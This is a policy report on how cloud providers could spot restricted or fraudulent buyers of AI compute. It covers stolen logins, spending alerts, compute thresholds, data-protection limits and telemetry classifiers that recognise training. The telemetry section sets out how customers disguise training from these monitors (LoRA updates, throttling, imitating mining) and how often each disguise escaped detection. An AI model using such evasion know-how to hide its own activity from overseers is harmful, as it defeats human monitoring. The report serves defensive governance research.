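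Microsoft describes a small supply chain. "Creators" wrote the software, and "providers" adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several levels of service and price. "Users" then made thousands of images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

The scale of the resale is uncertain. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a service with more than 3,500 users, but some of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another. In its complaint, Microsoft said only that the stolen services were worth more than $5,000, the minimum loss required by the anti-hacking law it was suing under.

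Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. The case became public in mid-January 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This account reflects only Microsoft's side of the civil case.

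Microsoft offered the Azure OpenAI Service only to customers who met its eligibility criteria. The thieves and their buyers used approved customers' access without applying themselves. A restricted user could reach AI chips the same way, by buying a stolen login, and would appear in the provider's records as an approved Danish or American firm.

Microsoft noticed the theft because of what the users made. Three of the users it later identified had gained access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules, so a more discreet group might have gone undetected for longer. A company that only rents out chips would not normally see what its customers make.

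### Why a takeover passes company checks

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, a payment-processing company in Minnesota, in February 2020. Between December 2020 and May 2021 he used his former employer's AWS account to mine cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He later pleaded guilty. Digital River was a genuine company throughout, and AWS would have learned nothing about Armbrust by checking its ownership again.

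After an account takeover, the customer's records are still accurate and only the user has changed. An account opened fraudulently has false records from the start, but its logins look consistent because the same impostor has always used it.

| Second check | Account opened with a stolen identity | Account taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Company register, owners and restricted-user lists | Passes if the victim is genuine and not restricted | Passes |
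| Comparison of devices and login locations with earlier use | Usually passes | Usually fails |
| Payment | May go through until the victim notices | May go through until the customer notices |
| Call to the customer on a number found independently | Exposes the fraud | Exposes the fraud |

A provider can compare each login with earlier ones by device, network, country and time of day. This check will raise false alarms when a customer uses a new laptop or takes a business trip, and it may miss a former employee using a familiar computer. The use of stolen keys is even harder to detect, because programs use keys from servers and there may be no personal device to recognise.

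When engineers in Shenzhen started logging in to Tarnholt's account, the provider could not have told from the logins alone whether Tarnholt had hired them, been bought by their employer or lost its passwords to thieves, so it would have had to ask. A theft victim will gladly answer, because it wants the thieves out and does not want to pay their bill, but a customer hiding its new owners has every reason to say the engineers are contractors.

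### Fresh authentication before a large order

Suppose Tarnholt is renting 64 chips, and a thief uses an engineer's stolen password to order 1,024. The provider could ask whoever placed the order to log in again with a physical security key before releasing more chips. This takes an honest engineer a few seconds and stops a thief who has only the password.

Some thieves can get past multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Tycoon 2FA, a criminal service that Microsoft and police disrupted in 2026, helped them do this and had claimed an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. A provider could therefore require a second named person at the customer, using a separate login, to approve the largest orders. Customers whose software orders chips automatically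 at night would need to approve a maximum order in advance.

Fresh authentication would not have stopped Ho or Parks, because each had set up his accounts himself and would have held the security key.

It would have done little against Storm-2139 either, because the group's customers sent separate requests for images and never had to place a large order. Microsoft advises customers to use a login tied to a particular user or program for serious work, or to monitor who has the keys and replace them regularly. If a customer replaces its keys every 30 days, a thief who steals one at a random time can use it for 15 days on average. That is still a long time, but much shorter than the years a key can work if it isn't replaced.

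### Checks when a customer wants a higher limit

New cloud accounts usually limit how much computing the customer can use. Ho and Parks both had to persuade their providers to raise the limit, which gave the providers a chance to check them before supplying most of the computing.

The simplest rule would be to refuse any increase and extend no more credit while a bill is overdue. Ho's unpaid bill of $1.8 million was about a third of what he took from AWS. If AWS had cut off his credit when he missed that payment, it might have avoided losing much of the other $3.4 million, depending on how much he had already used. The rule would also affect some honest start-ups waiting for an investor's money, but the provider could let them pay a deposit.

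Letting a customer pay later amounts to a loan, so a provider might also check the customer's credit. Merrill, a successful businessman, would probably have passed that check. The provider needed to contact Merrill, using details the applicant had not supplied, to confirm that the request came from him.

A call to the company would have reached Parks himself, so a better check would have been to ask for evidence of the 10,000 students, such as a contract with a school or a working website. The provider could also have compared his identity documents, payment details and devices with those of accounts it had already suspended. If it had required a government identity document from each account holder, Parks would have needed a new false identity each time the provider caught him.

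Reviewing customers when they request higher compute limits takes less work than reviewing every account. Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. Microsoft used detection software and legal action to cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent, which still left many. No provider could manually review that many accounts, but requests for large numbers of AI chips are far rarer.

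The limit has to cover everything the customer can rent. *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2024), published by the security firm Sysdig, describes a cryptocurrency mining operation that spread across less common AWS services and never triggered the requirement to get approval for more resources. It could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day. A cap on the account's total spending would catch this kind of growth even if each service stayed within its own limit.

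### Spending alerts

At the October 2026 price, Tarnholt's 64 chips cost about $4,200 a day. If a thief raised the number to 1,024, the charges would be about $2,800 an hour. An alert set at twice the normal daily spending would go out within three hours if the theft began at midnight. An alert set at twice the normal monthly bill would take almost four days if the theft began at the start of the month.

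If nobody read the alert over a 60-hour weekend, the account would run up about $168,000. To prevent this, the provider could automatically freeze new orders once spending passes the higher of two levels, while leaving the original 64 chips running so that Tarnholt's scans continue.

The alert also has to reach the right person. After Ho took over Merrill's card account, he changed its email address, so warnings sent there would have gone to him. A cloud provider can reduce this risk by requiring customers to authenticate again before changing contact details, and by sending a notice to the old address as well. In sign-up fraud, even the original address belongs to the impostor, so the provider's own staff need to see the alert.

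None of the published reports gives a false-alarm rate for these controls. Honest AI companies often grow suddenly, so an alert at twice normal spending would annoy many of them. Customers could set their own alerts to suit their plans, but the provider should choose the level at which its staff step in, because an impostor would set that level as high as possible.

### Who loses the money

Providers have a financial motive to stop customers who don't pay. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2024 that each customer check costs $39, so preventing one fraud the size of Parks's would pay for about 90,000 checks if the computing is valued at full price. A provider with idle chips loses less, mainly the cost of electricity, but even at a quarter of the full price, preventing that fraud would pay for more than 22,000 checks. When chips are scarce, the loss is closer to the full price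 because a paying customer could have rented the chips.

Even so, AWS kept supplying Ho after he missed a $1.8 million payment. This may be because account managers see a very large new customer as a success, much as Fowler Oldfield's manager at NatWest did.

A provider's motive is weaker in a takeover, because it can bill a real customer. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for controlling access by their users. A provider may still cancel a victim's bill to keep the customer, but if it insists on payment, the victim bears the loss and the provider has less reason to invest in better login checks. Microsoft had other reasons to pursue Storm-2139, since people were using its service to make sexual images of celebrities.

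A provider has no financial motive to detect a restricted user that pays its bills. After its sale to the Shenzhen group, Tarnholt would pass every control against theft. Its own engineers place the orders, a second manager approves them, the finance department expects the spending alerts, and the company pays about $2 million every month. If the provider discovers the Chinese parent, it may have to give up that money or apply for a licence.

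A penalty could restore the provider's motive to look for restricted users, but it would have to be large. Suppose the provider keeps 20 percent of Tarnholt's $24 million a year, or $4.8 million, as profit and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The expected penalty exceeds a year's profit only if the fine and other losses come to more than $48 million. An examiner should therefore not take a provider's success against fraud as evidence that it looks for restricted users. The examiner would learn more by asking how often the provider has investigated the ownership of a customer that always paid on time.

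## Reviews triggered by consumption and behaviour: what a provider can measure

A restricted user that pays its bills doesn't trigger fraud controls. But it still uses chips, draws power and moves data, and the provider records much of this for billing and maintenance. If the records don't match what the customer said at sign-up, the provider has a reason to review the customer again.

### Two early proposals

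Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that US providers reserve full customer checks for those who buy enough compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). They suggested starting at roughly the amount used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would add up each customer's use and issue warnings at 50 and 80 percent of that amount. A customer that reached 100 percent without passing the check would lose access.

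The idea came from the rule that US banks must report transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim expected their version to be much cheaper, because few customers train frontier models and most of the others would stay far below the threshold. Orders of that size also usually go through a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a December 2023 comment to BIS, Heim and Egan wanted the government to watch smaller customers too. They suggested that providers report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A jump in small orders from one country might mean that developers there were splitting up large projects.

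*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for providers. As record keepers, they would store usage data that investigators could consult after an incident. As verifiers, they would ask a large customer what it planned to run, use software to classify what it was actually running, and follow up when the classification was uncertain. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often collected the necessary data already.

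Lawmakers have since imposed duties based on compute thresholds, but mostly on developers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53, which regulates developers that exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Researchers have meanwhile tested whether a provider can recognise training from the outside and whether it can catch customers who split or disguise their work, both of which the early proposals largely assumed.

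### Counting operations

To compare a customer's compute use with such a threshold, a provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time in seconds, as in the earlier estimates for Tarnholt. Heim and Egan's example for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak.

compute = 48,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 5.184 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

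The customer would cross the threshold on day 61. The 50 percent warning would come on day 30 and the 80 percent warning on day 49. Starting the check at the first warning would be wiser, because the second leaves 12 days to finish work that may involve tracing owners through several countries.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, because it bills for them. It has to estimate utilisation, unless it reads the counters on the chips that show how busy they are. If it assumes full use, it gets an upper limit on the computation used, and the same customer appears to cross the threshold on day 24. The peak speed is also uncertain, because a provider that assumes 16-bit work could count only half the operations of a customer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

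Even a perfectly accurate count of a customer's compute includes failed experiments as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim note that total use during development can be two to four times what the final run needs. A customer whose total reaches 10<sup>26</sup> may therefore have used only a quarter to a half of that to train the final model.

Such a threshold would be useless for Tarnholt, the invented Danish customer with a Chinese parent, because the customer's 1,024 chips would need nearly eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The November 2026 rule on remote access does apply to Tarnholt, because the rule limits how much computing power Chinese-owned customers can use at one time. A provider that has to comply with both kinds of rule needs to track both the rate of computation and the running total of operations.

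### What the readings can and can't show

Heim and colleagues list sources of telemetry ranging from the invoice to counters inside the chip.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours rented | The most compute the customer can have used | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Roughly how many operations the chip performed | Whether they belonged to one large job or many small ones |
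| Traffic between chips | Which chips are working on the same job | What the job is for |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and the rhythm of their work | The exact number of operations, because power doesn't rise in proportion |
| Traffic to and from the internet | How much data enters and leaves, and which addresses it goes to | Who is using those addresses, and what encrypted data contains |

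Training an AI model produces a recognisable pattern in which thousands of chips compute briefly, exchange results and start again, with little traffic to the outside world. A finished model that serves the public sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and Heim and Egan expect its activity to dip at night, when people use it less.

A provider can tell from these patterns how a customer is using the chips, but not why. Tarnholt promised to train software that reads lung scans, and its language model would also register as training. The size of its order is a better clue to which of the two it was training.

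A finer classifier might recognise the type of model. This would help a provider apply the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, which depends on what a customer trains. But a recommender system and a language model can share a basic design, so the provider would still want evidence from the customer.

The real user is just as hard to identify. When Tarnholt sublets 16 of its original 64 chips, those 16 may stop exchanging data with the other 48, and their traffic may go to new addresses. These changes could indicate a tenant or a second Tarnholt project. Login records might help, but a tenant who connects through Tarnholt's own network would look like an employee. Telemetry gives the provider good reason to ask who is using the chips, but the provider needs another source of evidence to find out.

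### Can software recognise training?

Much of the early evidence comes from the MIT Supercloud dataset, published in 2022, which contains technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it could distinguish ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. They add that a commercial provider might do worse, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standardised software and only a few hardware set-ups, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if an error means reporting an honest customer to a regulator.

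Three papers published between June and October 2026 tested such software on disguised work as well, each with a different kind of meter.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 to record ten million readings a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

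| Test | Data | Classes | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud, as reported by Heim and colleagues | Over 3,000 jobs | Ten model architectures | 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 disguised runs | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier |
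| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one chip | Training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI work | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | At least 99% detected for three disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, rising to at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | Training or declared inference | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of such runs were caught within a day |

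The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tests involved different tasks. Recognising one of ten architectures is harder than deciding whether a chip is training at all, and a simulation leaves out many of the complications of a real building.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, such as slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing a little training into a lot of inference, and then retrained the classifier on the disguised runs. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. In the last round they let the evader study the previous classifier's internals, which produced the 43 to 87 percent in the table. This gives providers good reason to keep the classifier secret and to keep updating it.

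In both laboratory studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The chip then needs very little time to update the model, so the update is easy to hide among ordinary answers. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of these cases by looking for the brief dip in power that the update causes. LoRA is suited to adapting an existing model and is much less useful for building a new one from scratch.

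Jobs that ran on several chips at once were easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari identified at least 99.6 percent of them, even when they were disguised in ways the classifier hadn't been trained on, partly because the chips exchanged data with each other. This is encouraging for monitoring large customers, who have to connect many chips, but the machines in the test had at most eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If the same slowdown applied to Tarnholt, it would need between about 1,420 and 3,340 chips to do the work of 1,024, and its monthly bill would rise from about $2 million to between $2.8 million and $6.6 million. In small-scale training runs, Kimpson and colleagues found that the strongest disguise in their study required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. A customer that hides its activity therefore has to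 buy more compute, which makes it more likely to trigger a consumption review.

A rich customer might pay triple the rent, since that may still be a good deal if the only other way to get the chips is smuggling.

### Who reads the meter

A provider is better placed to check a customer than a government is to check a provider, because in an ordinary cloud rental the provider controls the software underneath the customer's programs. The customer can change its work but can't easily forge the provider's readings. The on-chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari used would suit these checks, and reading them doesn't slow the chips down. However, some large customers rent bare machines and install their own operating systems. The provider would then need a separate source of readings, such as a power meter on the rack.

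A government can't assume that the provider will report honestly on a customer worth $24 million a year. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe and Kimpson and colleagues' building meter are meant for this problem, because an outside inspector could own and seal them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where an inspector may be unable to trust either the chip or the computer it sits in.

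The building meter is the cheapest to install but would work poorly in a busy cloud. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one job took 90 percent of the peak power for AI work. If 20 customers of similar size share a building, their power cycles overlap on the same meter, and even a clear sign of training wouldn't show which customer was training. The meter also detects any other load with a similar regular cycle, so a positive result needs further checking.

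### Accounts that behave as one

Behaviour can also expose customers who pass the sign-up check thousands of times using different accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its AI model Claude, and were collecting the answers to train their own models. Anthropic linked accounts through signs such as shared payment methods, related internet addresses and activity that rose and fell together.

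One account asking Claude a few hundred questions looks like any other customer's. Anthropic found the pattern only by comparing accounts, and separate identity checks on each account might have missed it again. This is Anthropic's own description of its competitors' conduct, and it doesn't include how many such accounts went unnoticed.

The case concerns access to a finished model, not rented chips. Anthropic can examine the requests that people send to Claude, including repeated questions that would make good training material. A company that only rents out chips doesn't see anything comparable, but it could still compare payment cards, login addresses and when accounts start and stop work. It would also have far fewer accounts to compare, because someone would notice how many chips were in use if a customer tried to assemble a large training cluster from thousands of free trials.

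### Splitting the work

A customer that wants to stay under a threshold can divide its work, much as some bank customers break up large cash deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A developer can start training at one provider and move the partly trained model to the next, or it can train at several providers at once and combine the results as it goes.

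Suppose the customer with 48,000 H100s moves to a new provider every 20 days. Each of three providers counts a third of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so none of them reaches even the 50 percent warning. But each can see on the first day that a cluster this size would cross the threshold in about two months. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate for this reason. A rule that starts a review for any customer able to reach the threshold within 90 days would catch this customer at all three providers before it had done much computing there.

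The same rule would miss a customer that rented 12,000 chips from each of four providers at the same time. Each cluster alone would take about eight months to cross the threshold. To detect such a customer, the providers have to share information.

Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which would let two providers identify the large customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists to each other. Antitrust law may be an obstacle, but they note that US authorities have said well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information is unlikely to raise concerns. Seferis and Fist would have providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using coded identifiers instead of names.

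Their conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" rests on assumptions that fit some thresholds better than others. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That is plausible for a cluster of 48,000 chips, but the November rule's limit is only 758 H100s, which many small firms can supply. They also assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, so they count detection as successful if it forces a cheater to take three years or more. That standard suits developers racing to build the best model much better than those who only want a useful one.

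Any matching system also depends on accurate records of who owns each customer. If the Shenzhen group rents 300 chips through Tarnholt and 500 through a second subsidiary elsewhere, the providers will find no common customer unless both have the group on file as the ultimate parent. Tarnholt's provider still lists the two founders as its owners, so the sharing scheme would miss the match even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

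Better training software has made splitting training runs more practical. Rahman calculates that developers could now train large models across many small sites with ordinary internet connections, though less efficiently than in one place. This weakens any rule that relies only on detecting large clusters. He favours responses such as a registry of who holds which chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections. A split run needs more chips in total, so a registry covering most chips would contain more evidence of it. For rented chips, providers' invoices already contain much of that information, but someone would need permission to combine them.

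*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla? (2023)* considers another defence, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of what they are training, which an inspector could later examine. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, a run that uses 1,000 chips for 100 days leaves about 10,000 snapshots, and so does one that uses 10,000 chips for ten days. The second run's snapshots are spread over more chips, so a random sample of chips is more likely to include one. Splitting the work this way therefore can't improve a customer's chances of avoiding detection. However, the scheme needs special logging on the chips and an inspector who can sample them at every provider involved.

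### Encrypted work

Hospitals and banks have good reasons to encrypt their work through confidential computing, and a provider shouldn't treat it as suspicious.

Even with encryption, the provider knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data crosses the network. None of the three 2026 methods needs to read the customer's code. If the encrypted mode limits some of the readings on the chip, the provider can still measure power at the supply.

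The technology might also help verify a customer's purpose. The protected part of a chip can produce a signed statement about what it is running, so a customer could in principle prove that it had used a particular dataset or stayed below a certain amount of compute, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues describe this as promising but not yet proven in commercial use. It would work best with honest customers, because one with something to hide can decline to provide the proof unless its contract lets the provider require it.

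### Honest customers who grow

Much of the behaviour that looks suspicious is ordinary business. A start-up's pattern of use will change almost overnight when it finishes training its model and launches it. A research team may rent 500 chips for a month before a deadline, then none. A provider that suspended every customer whose behaviour changed would lose many of its best customers.

Egan and Heim argued that hardly anybody comes near their threshold by accident. That is fair at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would cost about $190 million in rent at the October 2026 price. It doesn't apply to limits measured in hundreds of chips, because at that scale ordinary AI companies can double their orders several times as they grow.

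For these customers, the provider could ask for a forecast of use at sign-up and let them revise it whenever their plans change. The start-up could give its launch date, and the research team its deadline. The provider would begin a review only when use departed from the latest forecast, and would first message the customer while leaving the existing chips running. The provider can also set its classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari expect commercial providers to choose that setting, while a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms.

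A forecast's weakness is that a dishonest customer can write one too. Tarnholt could have announced in January that it expected to need 1,024 chips by spring, and its growth would then have matched the forecast. A large revision to a forecast therefore calls for the same proof of funding as an unusually large bill. The provider should also keep old forecasts, because comparing them with new ones shows when a customer's plans have changed sharply, as when a company that planned for 64 chips in March 2025 plans for 1,024 less than a year later.

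## Data-protection limits on continued monitoring

To notice that a customer has changed, a provider has to keep information about the people who own and work for that customer. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what personal information a company may collect and what it may do with it. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher, for a serious violation.

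Most of the people affected work for honest customers. Lindgrund Robotik, an invented company in Augsburg, trains software for warehouse robots. Its two founders own 45 percent each, and an investment fund in Suzhou, China, owns the other 10 percent. Lindgrund rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt from a US provider with a sales office there, so the GDPR applies to the provider. The chips' combined TPP is about 12.7 million, so the provider would need a licence under the November 2026 US rule if a Chinese group bought Lindgrund.

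In December 2026 the provider re-verifies Lindgrund. It asks for the founders' passports, takes the login addresses of the company's 12 administrators from its own logs, and looks at how Lindgrund has used the chips.

### Whose data the provider holds

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it covers only part of the file.

| Record | Personal data? |
|---|---|
| Lindgrund's name, registration number and sales | No |
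| The founders' passports and shareholdings | Yes |
| Login addresses, with dates and times | Yes, because the provider knows which administrator uses each login |
| Chip hours and power draw for the whole account | Usually not, but yes if the customer is a freelancer |
| Chip hours for each named user | Yes |

The GDPR would still apply to the logs if the provider replaced the administrators' names with codes it could decode. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to someone who receives only the codes. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that coded data can be personal in certain circumstances, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If providers reported large customers to a central body under coded names, the providers would still be handling personal data, but the body might not be, provided it had no realistic way to identify anyone.

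The provider's duties also depend on its role. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" handles it on a controller's instructions. If Lindgrund stores videos of warehouse workers on the rented machines, Lindgrund is the controller and the provider is a processor. The provider may not watch the videos to check that they concern robots. If it did, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal justification.

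The provider is the controller for the re-verification file from the start. It has to tell the founders and administrators what data it collects and why. If it gets a founder's details from a register, it generally has a month to tell them. Banks can sometimes skip this notice because EU law expressly requires them to collect the data, but a provider following a US rule can't.

### Why a US duty is not a legal basis

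The GDPR requires a controller to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. One is a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, according to the provisions quoted in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank checking who owns its customers can rely on the EU's anti-money-laundering rules. The cloud provider has only section 744.24 of the US export regulations, which doesn't qualify because it is US law.

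European regulators faced the same problem in 2006 with a US law that required companies to set up hotlines for reporting accounting fraud. They decided that this requirement was not a legal obligation for data-protection purposes, but that companies might still justify the hotlines by their own legitimate interests.

Legitimate interests are also the provider's best legal basis. Its contract is with Lindgrund, so it can't claim that it needs the founders' data to carry out a contract with them. Consent is a poor basis for the administrators' logs, because employees can't freely refuse something their job requires, and anyone who consents can later withdraw consent.

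To rely on legitimate interests, the provider must pass three tests, according to Mondaq's summary of draft EU guidelines from 2024. The interest must be lawful, specific and real, the provider must need the data to pursue it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it.

The provider should pass the first test, since it wants to keep supplying its customers without breaking US law. The second depends on how much data it collects. On the third, the founders can reasonably expect questions from a supplier they pay about $1.6 million a month. The administrators, who own no part of the business, have a better argument against the provider keeping years of records of when and where they worked. They can object at any time, and the provider must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

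The EU or Germany could create a duty to verify large cloud customers, and the provider could then rely on that duty as a legal obligation. Germany could not simply declare that customer checks always outweigh privacy, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that member states may not fix the outcome of that balance in advance.

### Passports, login records and deletion dates

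Under the GDPR's minimisation rule, the provider may collect only what it needs. At sign-up it may need to see a passport to confirm that a founder exists. A year later it mainly needs to know whether the same people still own the company, which a passport does not show.

The shareholder list of a German private limited company is free to download from Germany's commercial register and gives each person's name, date of birth, place of residence and share of the company. A cloud provider could check this list every year and ask for a passport only when a new person appears.

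Suppose the provider has 1,000 customers like Lindgrund. If it asked each of them for two passports at sign-up and again at four yearly refreshes, it would collect 10,000 copies, compared with 2,000 if it asked only at sign-up and then used the register.

Under German passport law, only the holder or someone with the holder's consent may copy a German passport, and the copy must be clearly marked as a copy. Only the holder may pass it on. Lindgrund's office manager therefore shouldn't forward the founders' copies, and the provider shouldn't attach them to a US licence application. It is safer for the provider to look at the passport on a video call or through an identity service and record that it matched.

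Using software to compare a founder's face with their passport photo is even more sensitive, because the GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify someone. At present, the provider would normally need the founder's explicit consent and should offer another way to pass the check. Searching the news for founders' criminal convictions is also risky, because private companies may generally use such data only where EU or national law authorises it. Banks' perpetual KYC relies partly on news searches, so a cloud provider can't simply copy it.

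The purpose-limitation rule applies to login records. If the provider collected them only to keep intruders out, using them to look for a hidden Chinese owner is a new purpose, and the provider has to show that it is compatible with the original one. Stating both purposes when the account opens would be simpler. Either way, the sales team shouldn't use the records to find out when a customer's engineers are busiest.

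The provider also has to delete data it no longer needs. If the 12 administrators each log in twice a day on 220 working days, the provider collects 5,280 records a year. The 2024 US draft would have let the provider keep these records for as long as the account stayed open, plus two years. After five years, it would have 26,400 records.

The provider could instead have software compare each login's country with the countries Lindgrund declared, keep the result, and delete the full IP address after 90 days unless a review is open. It would then hold about 1,300 full records at a time. Deleting addresses would make it harder to investigate a takeover that went unnoticed for six months, so the provider might keep those of its largest customers' administrators for somewhat longer. The five-year US rule on export records is a good reason to keep the result of each ownership check, but it only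 weakly supports keeping every login.

### The 2022 ruling on owner registers

In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, rejected a distinction similar to the one Lindgrund's founders might draw if they said their shareholdings were business information, not private life. In that case, *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers*, Luxembourg's register had refused requests from a company and the beneficial owner of another to hide information about owners from the public.

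In its press release *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even a serious intrusion into private life, and that opening the registers would help. But an unlimited number of people could then look up an owner's financial situation, keep the information and spread it. The EU had previously given access to people with a "legitimate interest". The court found that the extra benefit of letting in everyone else did not outweigh the extra harm, and that the difficulty of defining a legitimate interest did not justify the change.

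Public access soon ended in Luxembourg, Belgium, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Malta and Austria, according to PayTechLaw. Luxembourg's later law opens its register to authorities, professionals with anti-money-laundering duties, and people who can show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering or terrorist financing (A&O Shearman). A cloud provider may not qualify for access, but Lindgrund's shareholder list is in a different register and remains public.

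The judgment struck down a provision of an EU directive and doesn't directly govern how cloud companies handle their files, but the court's reasoning fits re-verification well. The provider can justify asking who owns Lindgrund. It would have much more trouble justifying a database of every customer's owners that all its staff could search, or that it shared in full with competitors. Restricting access to a small compliance team takes little effort and addresses most of the court's concern.

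The campaign group Privacy First complains that the EU's newer directive gives so many people access to the registers that they are effectively public again. Chambers expects the Court of Justice to clarify when owners can have their details hidden because of a risk to their safety. If one of Lindgrund's founders won such protection, the provider would have to ask the founder directly for those details.

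### SCHUFA and automatic decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about a person without real human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice interpreted it for the first time in *OQ v Land Hessen*, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

A lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is already a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't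 know how the score worked.

Suppose a data company sells the provider a "diversion risk" score for each customer's owners, and the provider's software suspends any account with a high score. For a freelancer who rents chips in their own name, the score itself would probably be an automated decision. The data company couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that the provider suspended the account. It would need the person's explicit consent, an EU or national law that authorised the score, or proof that the score was necessary for a contract with that person. Even if the company relied on consent or a contract, the person could demand human review, give their side and challenge the result.

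Lindgrund is a company, so cutting off its access to chips would usually be a decision about the company, which Article 22 doesn't cover. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies if the software acted because of a founder's personal score, since the founder could lose their business. Blocking one administrator's login for an hour would hardly count as a serious effect, but permanently barring that person from every customer's account might.

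This distinction lets providers keep the details of some behaviour-triggered reviews secret. A classifier that reads Lindgrund's power draw reveals nothing about any one person, so the GDPR does not require the provider to explain it. Scores about people are harder to keep secret. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet, which also sells data to banks for KYC. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain in understandable terms how it had used her data. If it claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court would decide how much it had to disclose.

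Human review counts only if the reviewer can change the outcome. If a provider's analyst approved every suspension in 20 seconds, the software would still be making the decision. The provider could record how often analysts overrule the software and how long each review takes.

### Handing the file to governments

The provider's German office sends Lindgrund's file to the head office in Virginia. According to Mondaq, a transfer under the EU's guidelines takes place when someone subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a separate company outside the EU. Sending the file is therefore a transfer if the German office belongs to a subsidiary. Lindgrund also makes a transfer when it sends the administrators' details to the American company.

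An American company can receive the data if it has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which the EU accepts the company's data protection as adequate, or has signed the EU's standard contract terms. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the French politician who challenged it appealed. Courts struck down both earlier arrangements, so a provider would be sensible to have the contract terms ready.

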